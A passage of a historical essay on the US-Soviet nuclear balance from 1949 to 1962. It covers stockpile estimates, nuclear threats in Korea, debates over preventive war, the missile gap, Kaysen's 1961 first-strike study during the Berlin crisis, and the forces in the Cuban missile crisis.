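|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 170 to 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 290 | 60 to 1 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 410 | 18 to 1 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 790 | 17 to 1 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 1,050 | 10 to 1 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 1,550 | 11 to 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,200 | 12 to 1 |

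The improvement in delivery was just as important. The Air Force had about 60 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb at the end of 1948 and more than 260 in June 1950. But Air Force planners in 1950 thought they would need three months to bomb the Soviet Union into submission, partly because they had too few bases and too little fuel overseas. The B-47, a jet bomber much harder to intercept than the B-29, joined its first units in 1951, and there were more than 1,000 of them by the end of 1955. They needed overseas bases or refuelling in the air to reach most Soviet targets, but by then the United States had bases in Britain and Morocco and a fleet of tanker aircraft.

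So the American lead in deployable capability grew after the monopoly ended, but the United States was losing its ability to fight a nuclear war without suffering a nuclear attack in return. If an American first strike had destroyed 90% of the Soviet bombs, then on the estimates in the table, the Soviet Union would have had, on average, half a bomb left in 1950 and 20 left in 1955. Most of those 20 would have threatened London or Paris more than New York, but that still mattered to the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe.

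Njolstad describes how, after the Soviet test, American planners made destroying Soviet nuclear forces the bombers' first task, ahead of attacking industry or armies moving west. They had to find the Soviet bombs and airfields to do this, but they still had very little information about the country's interior.

### Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, when the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. The American advantage did not prevent the attack. The end of the monopoly does not seem to have caused it either. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to invade. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. He later told Kim that the Chinese communists, who had just won their civil war, could now give more attention to Korea. Holloway concludes that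 their victory mattered more to Stalin than the Soviet bomb, because Stalin knew how few bombs he had.

Still, the invasion is weak evidence that nuclear threats fail, because nobody had made one. The United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left it out of a public list of places American forces would defend. A government with far more bombs than its rival still has to persuade the rival that it might use them to defend a particular place.

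After the invasion Truman tried to do that indirectly, as he had during the Berlin blockade. In July he sent B-29s to Britain, and this time they could carry atomic bombs and had all their parts except the nuclear cores on board. At the end of the month he sent ten more to Guam, and someone, probably Acheson, told *The New York Times*. Dingman finds no sign that either move changed what the Soviet Union or China did. Acheson also wanted both moves to impress the British, who had doubts about American policy towards China, and Truman may have hoped they would quiet his Republican critics.

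China's decision to enter the war that autumn is harder to explain for those who believe in the value of nuclear superiority. American troops were already fighting in Korea, and China had no nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who opposed entering the war feared that the United States would use the bomb to avoid defeat. Those in favour answered that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the Americans. Stalin encouraged them by telling Mao Zedong that the United States was not ready for a big war. The United States had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union, which had no good way to deliver its own to American territory. Even so, the Soviet arsenal helped give China the confidence to attack American troops.

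On 30 November 1950, with that army in retreat, Truman told reporters that using the bomb was always under active consideration. He added, wrongly, that the commander in the field would be in charge of its use. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman's advisers had few good ways to use the bomb. Chinese troops were too spread out to make good targets, and American troops might be close by. An attack on cities or bases in China could widen the war and lead the Soviet Union to bomb Japan. American generals also wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe. When an official called the bomb America's "political ace" at a meeting in January 1951, Acheson replied that it was a "political liability" that would terrify allies without worrying the Soviet Union.

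Truman went further in April 1951, when his advisers reported that Soviet and Chinese forces were gathering for what might be a much larger attack. He ordered the transfer of nine complete atomic bombs to the Air Force, and bombers carried them to Guam, the first time since 1945 that the United States had sent complete nuclear weapons abroad. The bombers were to strike bases in China if aircraft from outside Korea launched a major attack on American and allied forces. Chinese troops did begin a large ground offensive that month, but no such air attack came, and the bombers left after armistice talks began in July. The deployment may have deterred the attack that Truman feared, or nobody may have planned one, since the evidence for it was a build-up of forces that might have been defensive.

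The best-known claim that nuclear coercion worked concerns the end of the Korean War. In January 1956 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, said in *Life* magazine that he had warned China in 1953 that the United States would use nuclear weapons unless the armistice talks made rapid progress. He inferred that the threat had worked, and Eisenhower later said much the same. Some historians have accepted this, and the armistice did follow in July 1953, two months after Dulles supposedly sent the warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister.

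The American records make the story doubtful. According to the notes of the meetings in May, Dulles told Nehru only that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a greater military effort and might widen the area of fighting. When Nehru raised the subject again the next day, Dulles let it drop. On 20 May, Eisenhower's advisers had approved a plan for nuclear attacks on China, but it needed a year of preparation, and he gave no order to begin. The American ambassador in Moscow had instructions to avoid anything that sounded like an ultimatum. Holloway writes that the administration sent nuclear weapons to Guam, while Dingman finds that Eisenhower approved a deployment in June that had not taken place when the armistice was near. Dingman calls the American moves of 1953 the mildest of the war.

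The order of events also counts against Dulles's claim. Stalin died on 5 March, and on 30 March, seven weeks before Dulles met Nehru, China accepted in principle that prisoners need not return home against their will. The dispute over prisoners had been the main obstacle to an armistice. Holloway, citing Russian archives, considers Stalin's death the key event. Chinese leaders might still have worried about what Eisenhower, a general who had promised to end the war, would do with a much larger arsenal. Such general fear leaves little trace in the records, so one can't rule it out, but suggesting that it played a part is a weaker claim than the one Dulles made.

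### The argument for preventive war

The United States could get little from its lead by making threats, but it could also use the lead to fight a preventive war. Some Americans argued for such a war against the Soviet Union from 1946 until at least 1954. A *preventive war* is one that a country starts because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later. It differs from a *pre-emptive attack*, which a country launches because it believes the rival is about to strike.

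They reasoned that the Soviet Union was hostile and would build a large nuclear arsenal, that war with it was likely sooner or later, and that the later war would be far worse for the United States. One can write this as a comparison of expected losses. Let *E* be the loss from an early war, *L* the loss from a later one, *P* the chance that the later war happens if nobody starts the early one, and *s* the chance that an early war would remove the danger for good. The early war costs less on average only if

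*E* < *s* × *P* × *L*.

If the later war would be ten times as bad as the early one, and the early one were certain to succeed, the argument holds whenever the chance of a later war is above 10%. If the early war had a 50% chance of success, the chance of a later war would have to be above 20%. People who disagreed about preventive war mostly disagreed about *P* and *s*, or rejected the calculation because it justified killing millions of people for something their government had not yet done. If *E* counts only American losses, the calculation leaves out the Soviet dead.

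John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the government on nuclear weapons, put *P* close to one. He reportedly said that war with the Soviet Union was bound to come. According to *Life*'s 1957 obituary, he had also said that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark is second-hand and may have been partly a joke, but it fits what his colleagues remembered of his views.

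The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is harder to classify. After the war he proposed that the Western countries press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. Newspapers reported that a talk he gave at a London school in November 1948 called for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Russell complained that they had misrepresented him. In the 1950s, while campaigning for nuclear disarmament, he denied ever having supported preventive war, but he admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had. He said he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. His defenders see this as a plan for compellence, and his critics see it as a plan for war if compellence failed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Soviet government probably would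 have refused, given how it treated the Baruch Plan.

Preventive war had support in the government well beyond the Air Force. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had no objection to "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs". Ofstie sat on the board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini, under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board's final report recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike an enemy who was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to Truman and marked the passages on aggression as a political matter for him to decide, but did not argue against them.

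In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic plants within a week if ordered to. The head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Anderson's confidence is hard to justify, because American planners had known little about those plants a year earlier. An attack that missed some of them would have started a world war without ending the Soviet programme.

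Truman rejected preventive war on principle. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." NSC 68 also considered the option and gave practical as well as moral reasons against it. It predicted that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army would then take most of Europe and Asia. The Harmon committee had reached much the same conclusion in May 1949. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that the United States and its allies would lose Western Europe and have to invade it again, as they had in 1944. In the formula, *s* was low and *E* was high, especially for the allies the war was supposed to protect.

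Truman's decision was easiest to defend while the American arsenal was small. By 1953 the arsenal was much more effective, and the practical objections were weaker. That September Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that if the arms race went on indefinitely, they might have to consider whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles.

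Eisenhower also rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to the Pacific in ruins, with no government and its people starving. That August he told reporters that a preventive war had become impossible because it would leave cities destroyed and many thousands dead. The national security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled it out. But he did not rule out striking first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent, and the Air Force continued to plan for that.

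The Cold War ended without the nuclear war that von Neumann expected, so rejecting his advice turned out well. This doesn't prove that he overestimated the risk, since a country can take a large risk and be lucky. But he seems to have treated a later war as certain, which it was not.

*A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) argues that this kind of thinking was more common than earlier historians realised, and that it influenced policy even though nobody started a war. American officials expected to lose their nuclear lead whatever they did, which gave them a reason to use it soon. Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, told Truman's National Security Council in January 1951 that nuclear superiority was a wasting asset, best used before the Soviet stockpile grew much larger. According to Dingman, nobody at the meeting disagreed. In May 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon made a similar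 argument for drastic action in Korea, and Eisenhower rejected it.

Trachtenberg also claims that changes in the balance affected how much risk American officials would accept. He says they were cautious in Korea in late 1950, when rearmament had barely begun, and more willing to widen the war in 1953, after the buildup had produced results. The claim fits their plans better than their actions. Eisenhower's advisers discussed nuclear attacks on China more seriously than Truman's had, but Truman sent complete bombs across the Pacific in 1951 and Eisenhower made no comparable move before the armistice. The larger arsenal made American officials more confident, but they still worried about allies, Japan and Soviet retaliation.

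In July 1955 Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva and told them over dinner that a country that used modern nuclear weapons risked destroying itself. Khrushchev recalled going home encouraged, because he had realised that his enemies "probably feared us as much as we feared them". The United States had about 12 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union that year.

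## The missile gap and the Berlin crisis, 1957 to 1961

In July 1955, the Soviet air force showed off its new M-4 jet bomber near Moscow. Western observers counted far more of the aircraft than they had thought existed, probably because the same planes flew past more than once. For the next six years, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in bombers and then in missiles, although it was well behind in both.

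### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

American analysts had few facts to check the display against. They estimated how many bombers Soviet factories had room to build, and forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960. Air Force officers and Democratic senators warned of a "bomber gap", and Congress voted more money for B-52s. In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began photographing Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than expected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Superiority of US Vis-à-Vis the Soviet Union* (1962) still listed only about 150 Soviet heavy bombers, compared with 529 American ones.

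The worry then moved to missiles. In October 1957, two months after its full-range ICBM test, the Soviet Union used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history, American intelligence was ill prepared for his shift from a large army to long-range bombers and missiles.

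American officials knew they still had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, but they worried about a first strike. Most American bombers stood on a few dozen airfields, and an ICBM could reach them in about half an hour. A few hundred Soviet missiles might therefore destroy most of the American force on the ground, however large it was. One intelligence estimate in the State Department's published records treated it as a crucial question whether Soviet leaders would think they could gain a decisive advantage this way in 1961.

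Nobody in Washington knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had. U-2s had covered only part of the country when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960 and Eisenhower stopped the flights. Analysts again based their estimates on what the Soviet Union could build and what they thought its leaders would want. In another estimate from those years, they called their figures for later years "highly tentative", but politicians and journalists who repeated such figures often left out the warning.

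The intelligence agencies also disagreed. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had forecast in 1960 that the Soviets would have 200 ICBMs ready on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA had forecast 150 and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. The services need not have been dishonest, because there was so little evidence that each could choose the assumptions that suited it without contradicting any known fact.

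Democrats used the missile gap against the Republicans, and Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not explain why without revealing what the U-2s had photographed. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said the bomber gap had always been a fiction and the missile gap appeared to be one too.

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, later told the Boston public broadcaster WGBH that the new administration knew by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. His superior, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by saying something similar to reporters. Gilpatric may have remembered the discovery as earlier or more definite than it was, because as late as June the official estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers was still 50 to 100.

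### The estimate of September 1961

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona satellite, which photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film back to earth in a capsule. Analysts learned what a missile site looked like from pictures of the Soviet test ranges, and could then search for the same layout elsewhere. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, also supplied missile intelligence. Gresham, a writer on military history, says some of it went into the revised estimate.

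The intelligence agencies issued that revision in September 1961 as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department has since published. The agencies now estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. Just before the revision, opinions within the government had ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document in the State Department's records.

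| Source of figure | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later evidence | 4 at Plesetsk, plus test-range pads | roughly 100 |

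The American Prospect (1994) reports that the Soviet Union had four missiles in place in 1961, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. It could also have fired a few from its test range. The CIA's 1960 forecast was therefore more than 20 times too high, and even the lower end of the September estimate was probably slightly too high. The new forecast for 1963 was about right.

The analysts attributed the low number to the first Soviet ICBM, which worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely. They thought Soviet leaders had therefore decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile. American forecasters had taken the 1957 test as a sign that a large force was coming, and Khrushchev encouraged that belief.

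American intelligence had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles aimed at the United States, but it had done much better on those that could reach Europe. In the September estimate, it put the number of Soviet launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles at 250 to 300, nearly the same as before. Most were in the western Soviet Union, within range of American allies.

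The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the lower figures for ICBMs and held that about 50 launchers were in service. Even by his count, the United States was ahead by then. The Joint Chiefs listed 62 American ICBMs at the start of 1962, along with 80 missiles on Polaris submarines and more than 1,300 long-range bombers.

### The war plan behind the defence of Berlin

The missile estimates came during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had first demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin in November 1958, when, by later estimates, he had no ICBMs in service. At a meeting with Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he said that unless the Western powers agreed to a new status for the city by December, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes to West Berlin. On 13 August, the East German government began to build a wall around West Berlin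 to stop East Germans from leaving.

NATO did not have enough troops nearby to hold West Berlin against a determined attack, so the city's defence rested on an American threat to use nuclear weapons. The plan for carrying out that threat was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year, or SIOP-62, which had taken effect in April. It resembled massive retaliation, the policy Dulles had announced in 1954. Under that policy, Njolstad explains, even a limited attack might bring a devastating nuclear response.

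Carl Kaysen was a Harvard economist working for McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) described the US plan for nuclear war and its expected results. With less than 28 hours to prepare, the military could launch only part of the force, and at the shortest notice only the aircraft and missiles already on alert.

| | Alert force | Full force |
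|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles and other carriers | 874 | 2,258 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,447 | 3,423 |
| Aiming points | 480 | 1,077 |
| Casualties, share of Soviet population | 37% | 54% |
| Casualties, share of Chinese population | 10% | 16% |
| Casualties in Eastern Europe | 1.4 million | 4 million |

Kaysen's covering memo gives the Soviet percentages as deaths, but the table he took them from lists them as casualties. For the Soviet population of the time, they come to roughly 80 million and 120 million people. The planners counted only the first 72 hours, so the eventual toll would probably have been higher. They also expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States from Soviet weapons.

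The plan's 16 options all had the same purpose and differed mainly in how many aircraft and missiles would be ready to launch. Each combined Soviet bases and cities in one list of targets, which included China whether or not it had joined the war. Kaysen asked whether such an attack would be a suitable next step if Soviet forces turned back three Western divisions on the road to Berlin, and whether the president would be ready to order it.

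Kaysen also saw a danger in false alarms. The bombers could take off on warning and turn back before reaching Soviet territory, but once back at base they would need about eight hours before they could fly again. Recalling them would therefore weaken the force during that time, and Kaysen worried that this would make people reluctant to accept that an alarm was false.

### Kaysen's smaller first strike

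Kaysen worked on an alternative with Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, and sent it on 5 September 1961 to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. The plan was for a surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, for use if Western forces suffered a serious defeat in Europe. Bombers would carry out the first wave because American missiles were still too few and too unreliable.

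The attack had 88 aiming points: 46 were the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 were forward bases where the bombers would refuel on their way to America, and 16 covered what were thought to be eight ICBM sites. Strikes on the forward bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 21 of these were close enough to another point for one aircraft to bomb both, so the raid needed 41 bombers over their targets. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, 55 would enter Soviet airspace.

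The bombers would fly in low and separately, at many places along the border, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen assumed that Soviet air defences, which worked poorly against low-flying aircraft, would shoot none down. The allowance for losses, which he called "quite arbitrary", covered breakdowns and the hazards of low flying. If the bombs exploded in the air over their targets, he expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and probably not much more than 500,000.

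The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets and would spare his cities if he spared American and European ones. Meanwhile, further waves would attack whatever had survived. Kaysen thought the raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but he wrote that the Soviet Union might detect it in time to launch most of its force. He wanted the military to study and rehearse it before anyone relied on it.

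American losses would have depended on how much of the Soviet force survived. Kaysen assumed for his calculations that the Soviet Union could deliver a total of about 1,640 megatons. If only a few megatons hit American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a small number of large bombs could nearly wipe out New York and Chicago.

The range of five to 13 million deaths describes a raid that destroyed more than 99% of Soviet firepower. This follows from Kaysen's own assumptions that a single Soviet heavy bomber carried four megatons and a single ICBM carried seven. If 10% of that firepower had survived, the Soviet Union would have had about 164 megatons left. Kaysen charted American deaths for that case and for the cases where half or all of the force survived, though he could not say how likely each was.

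SIOP-62 shows how hard it would have been to reach 99%. Its planners aimed several weapons at many targets and still hoped for only an average 87% chance that at least one would explode at each aiming point. At that rate, about 11 of Kaysen's 88 points would have escaped, and his plan used far fewer aircraft. Surprise might have made up some of the difference. But his target list also left out missile submarines at sea. The Joint Chiefs estimated that the Soviet Union had about 90 submarine-launched missiles in early 1962. Their range was only 350 nautical miles, so the submarines would have had to come close to the American coast, but the raid could not have stopped any already there.

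Europe, which the war was meant to protect, was in more danger than the United States. Kaysen allowed 25 aiming points for the shorter-range missiles near the western Soviet border and left them to the second wave. Later that month, the intelligence agencies estimated that the region had about 75 sites, and that all the ready missiles at a site could take off within a few minutes of each other. Kaysen's appendix on casualties covered only the United States. For Europe, he suggested that a threat to Soviet cities might prevent retaliation. If the threat failed and even 25 of about 250 launchers survived, the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of the largest cities in Western Europe. Tens of millions of Europeans could easily have died.

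### How Kennedy and his advisers received it

Kaysen's idea was less new to the military than to the White House. According to The American Prospect, U.S. officers had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive strike since 1957, and senior military and intelligence officials presented an assessment of those plans to Kennedy in July 1961. The surviving note of that meeting is brief, and historians disagree about whether it concerned an American first strike or a Soviet one.

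On 13 September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on the existing nuclear war plan. In the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), he warned that even if the United States attacked first, some Soviet long-range weapons would probably hit the United States.

Six days later, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) by Major William Smith, an Air Force officer on Taylor's staff. Kennedy responded with questions for General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command. He wanted to know whether the military could leave cities, China or Eastern Europe out of an attack, and whether a limited first strike was feasible, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001). The list of questions, which Taylor sent in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer,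 September 19*, also included a concern that the existing plan was too rigid for a surprise first strike if fighting over Berlin escalated.

Power met Kennedy the next day. He did not believe the new estimate of about 20 Soviet ICBM pads and wanted to resume U-2 flights to look for more. He also advised that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the most important targets. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles. Lemnitzer reported a week later that it would take five to ten minutes with crews on alert and missiles fuelled, and up to three hours from routine standby. A surprise attack thus had its best chance in calm times, but Kaysen's was meant for use during a war in Europe, when Soviet crews would be on alert.

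Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms on 11 October that SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan and that more flexibility would have to wait until American forces could better survive an attack. He did not object to striking first, which his own plan already allowed. But the military did not prepare Kaysen's alternative, so the massive attack was still Kennedy's only option.

Some of the civilians were appalled. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, reportedly told Kaysen that he was crazy. In the summary of *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*, held by Digital Commonwealth, Kaysen answers such criticism by saying that he and Rowen never urged anyone to carry out the attack. This is consistent with their paper, in which they asked for a study, but they also argued there that the choice might come down to their raid or SIOP-62.

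The frankest discussion took place on 10 October 1961, when Kennedy and his advisers reviewed a sequence of responses to a blockade of Berlin. The sequence began with small military probes, followed by a naval blockade, a larger ground war, and finally nuclear weapons. The nuclear stage had three steps: a few strikes to show resolve, limited use on the battlefield, and general war. Kennedy asked whether the first two could happen without leading to the third.

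Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, thought they probably could not. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he argued that limited strikes would tempt the Soviet Union to attack the United States, so Washington should seriously consider making a large attack first. He said the United States could then "in some real sense be victorious", but might lose if it let the other side go first. McNamara disagreed. He thought neither side could be sure of winning by striking first, and that both would suffer enormous damage.

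Nitze and McNamara had the same intelligence and forces, but they disagreed about what a victory was worth if some Soviet weapons got through. The Joint Chiefs did not resolve the question the following April, when they defined nuclear superiority as the ability to disarm an enemy's nuclear forces, end the war on good terms and survive as a nation. They said that the United States was superior, but also that the Soviet Union could damage it severely and send about 200 bombers over North America on two-way missions. By the strictest reading of their definition, the United States did not have superiority in 1962, although it was far ahead in almost every count of weapons.

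Schwarz (2013) writes in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Kennedy administration strongly considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Burr says that Kennedy and his staff considered it briefly and that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war. The documents fit Burr's account better. Kennedy asked serious questions about a first strike, but there is no sign that he came close to ordering one. He set out the graduated sequence as his preferred approach in a letter of 20 October to General Lauris Norstad, the allied commander in Europe (White House, 1961). He formally adopted it three days later.

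### Gilpatric's speech

Kennedy could keep the September estimate secret and let Khrushchev go on bluffing, or he could let Khrushchev know that the bluff had failed. Kennedy chose to tell him and gave the task to Gilpatric, who spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961.

Gilpatric did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how the United States knew. According to Burr, he said only that "their Iron Curtain is not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts. In the excerpts Time printed, he was much more specific about American strength. He mentioned 600 heavy bombers and claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by launching one. He also spoke of tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, but that total included short-range weapons, and the main war plan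 used fewer than 2,300.

If the claim about retaliation was true, the fear behind the missile gap had no basis, because even a perfectly timed attack would leave the Soviet Union open to at least equal damage.

Several officials had worked on the speech, and Kennedy read it in advance. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric recalled that the speech was meant to convince Moscow that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade European allies to build up their conventional forces so that NATO would not have to turn to nuclear weapons at once. He thought it had helped in his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers soon afterwards.

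It is harder to show that the speech helped with Moscow. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. He may already have known that the United States had lowered its estimates of his missile force, because the columnist Joseph Alsop had reported this in late September. But he also had other reasons to drop the deadline. The wall had stopped the flight of East Germans to the West, his ally's most urgent problem, and he and Kennedy had begun a private correspondence. The speech did not end the tension either. On 27 October, six days later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in Berlin.

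Nitze was sure that American superiority had made Khrushchev back down, and some scholars who compare many crises statistically also count this one as a win for the stronger side. *America's Cold Warrior* makes the good objection that the American advantage was much the same in October as at the start of the summer, or in 1958 when Khrushchev made his first demand. If that advantage made him back down, it should also have kept him from starting the crisis. Other scholars question whether either side won, since Western troops stayed in Berlin but the wall stayed too. American nuclear strength probably helped to keep Khrushchev from blocking the access routes by force, but it did not stop him from threatening to, or from closing the border inside the city.

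The speech may also have done harm by encouraging Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. He had used a supposed lead in missiles to make up for a real shortage, and after the speech he no longer could. New ICBMs would take years to build, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. Schwarz adds that American superiority and the American missiles in Turkey made Soviet leaders suspect that Washington was tempted by a first strike. The plans of 1961 show that the suspicion had some basis, even though Kennedy did not intend to attack.

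The case that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba is still incomplete. Khrushchev made the decision in the spring of 1962, about seven months after the speech, and he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. He already knew how many missiles he had, so he learned nothing new about his own weakness from the speech, but now his opponents, his allies and the public knew about it too.

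### The actual, believed and public balance

| Period | Missiles actually in service | What Washington believed | What Khrushchev knew | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to 1960 | Few on either side, with a small American lead by late 1960 | A large Soviet lead was possible or likely soon | He had almost none | The Soviet Union was ahead |
| September 1961 | United States ahead | United States ahead | He was behind | Mostly the old story |
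| After 21 October 1961 | United States ahead | United States ahead | He was behind, and Washington knew it | United States ahead |

The actual nuclear balance would have determined how many people died in a war. What Washington believed about the balance affected how much it spent and what risks it was willing to take. The balance as publicly understood affected elections and allies' confidence in the United States.

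The Soviet Union had bluffed about missiles it did not have, and the mistaken belief in its lead helped produce an American buildup that continued after the mistake was corrected. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* describes how Kennedy, who had campaigned on a Soviet lead, began to boast of an American one and to hint at using nuclear weapons first. He also kept building missiles. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force had wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM, and later reduced its request to 2,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, which was still about ten times the Soviet ICBM force expected for 1963.

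While it lasted, Khrushchev's bluff made the Soviet Union look like an equal when it had a handful of ICBMs, and it may have made Western governments more careful over Berlin. But he could not safely act on a strength he knew he lacked. Kennedy's senior advisers made this point in a report to him on 23 August 1962, during the summer when Soviet ships were carrying nuclear missiles to Cuba. The report said that Soviet leaders had been cautious while relying on "a capability which they knew existed mainly in their opponents' minds", and might take more risks now that the capability was becoming real.

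## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to keep out further weapons, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already there. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. By then both governments knew that the United States was far ahead in nuclear arms, so the crisis has become a central case in the argument over whether such a lead gives political power.

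### The forces of October 1962

| | United States | Soviet Union (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles within range | 112 | 0 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,479 | 160 |
| Warheads available to attack the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 310 |

These figures come from *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), which counts the weapons each side could have used. The American bombers and ICBMs are those ready in early November, when the alert peaked, a week after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. On 19 October, Strategic Air Command had only 653 bombers and 1,422 weapons ready. The Soviet total is well below the older estimate of 481 for the end of 1962, partly because Norris leaves out missile submarines, which played no part in the crisis.

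All but about 40 of the Soviet warheads were on bombers, which would have had to get past American and Canadian fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Norris thinks these defences would probably have stopped every bomber. That may be too confident, since nobody tested the defences in a war, but missiles had a much better chance of getting through. In Europe the two sides were roughly equal, each with about 500 weapons for use against the other's territory or allies.

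Both leaders had a fair idea of the nuclear balance. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, recalled that Kennedy's briefers put the American advantage at four to one in ICBMs and perhaps eight to one overall. According to the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov, Khrushchev and his advisers thought they were behind by about 17 to 1.

### What the missiles in Cuba added

The Soviet Union planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba, with two missiles for each. Twenty-four launchers were for the R-12, which could reach Washington, and 16 were for the R-14, which could reach almost any American city. Only the R-12s arrived before the blockade. The Soviet Union also sent nuclear weapons to defend the island against invasion.

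| Weapon | Warheads sent | Yield of each | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 missile | 36 | 1 megaton | 2,100 km |
| R-14 missile (missiles never arrived) | 24 | 1 megaton | 4,500 km |
| FKR-1 cruise missile | 80 | 14 kilotons | 80 to 100 km |
| Luna rocket | 12 | 2 kilotons | 30 to 40 km |
| Bomb for Il-28 aircraft | 6 | 12 kilotons | 1,100 km |

There were 158 warheads in total, 98 of them for the last three types. American officials did not know that these 98 were there, and McNamara doubted that even the warheads for the larger missiles had arrived.

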